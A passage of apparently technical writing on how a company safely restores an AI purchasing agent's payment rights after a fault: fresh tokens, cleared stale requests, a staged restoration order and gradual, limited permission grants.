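After fixing the fault, the company should issue new tokens instead of reactivating the old ones. An attacker may have copied the old tokens, and the agent may have stored payment requests that it would resend as soon as the block ended. PORTICO avoids both problems by reopening a closed grant only after a new trusted event, such as a person's approval, and then issuing a new handle. The old handle stays invalid even after the agent regains the same right.

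For the purchasing agent, the company could restore spending in this order:

1. A clerk deletes payment requests left over from before the withdrawal and settles those with an unknown outcome.
2. The authorization server records a new grant and issues new payment tokens. The payment server continues to refuse every token issued before the new grant.
3. The payment provider sets a low spending limit.
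4. An administrator removes the gateway rule last, so that no payment can go out while the other settings are still changing.

The agent doesn't need all its former rights back at once. The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more as needed, and MiniScope lets a user grant a permission for a single use, for one session or permanently. After a wrong payment, the director could approve the first few payments individually and then allow payments for one session at a time, with a limit of $500 a day until the clerk has reconciled a full week without finding an error.
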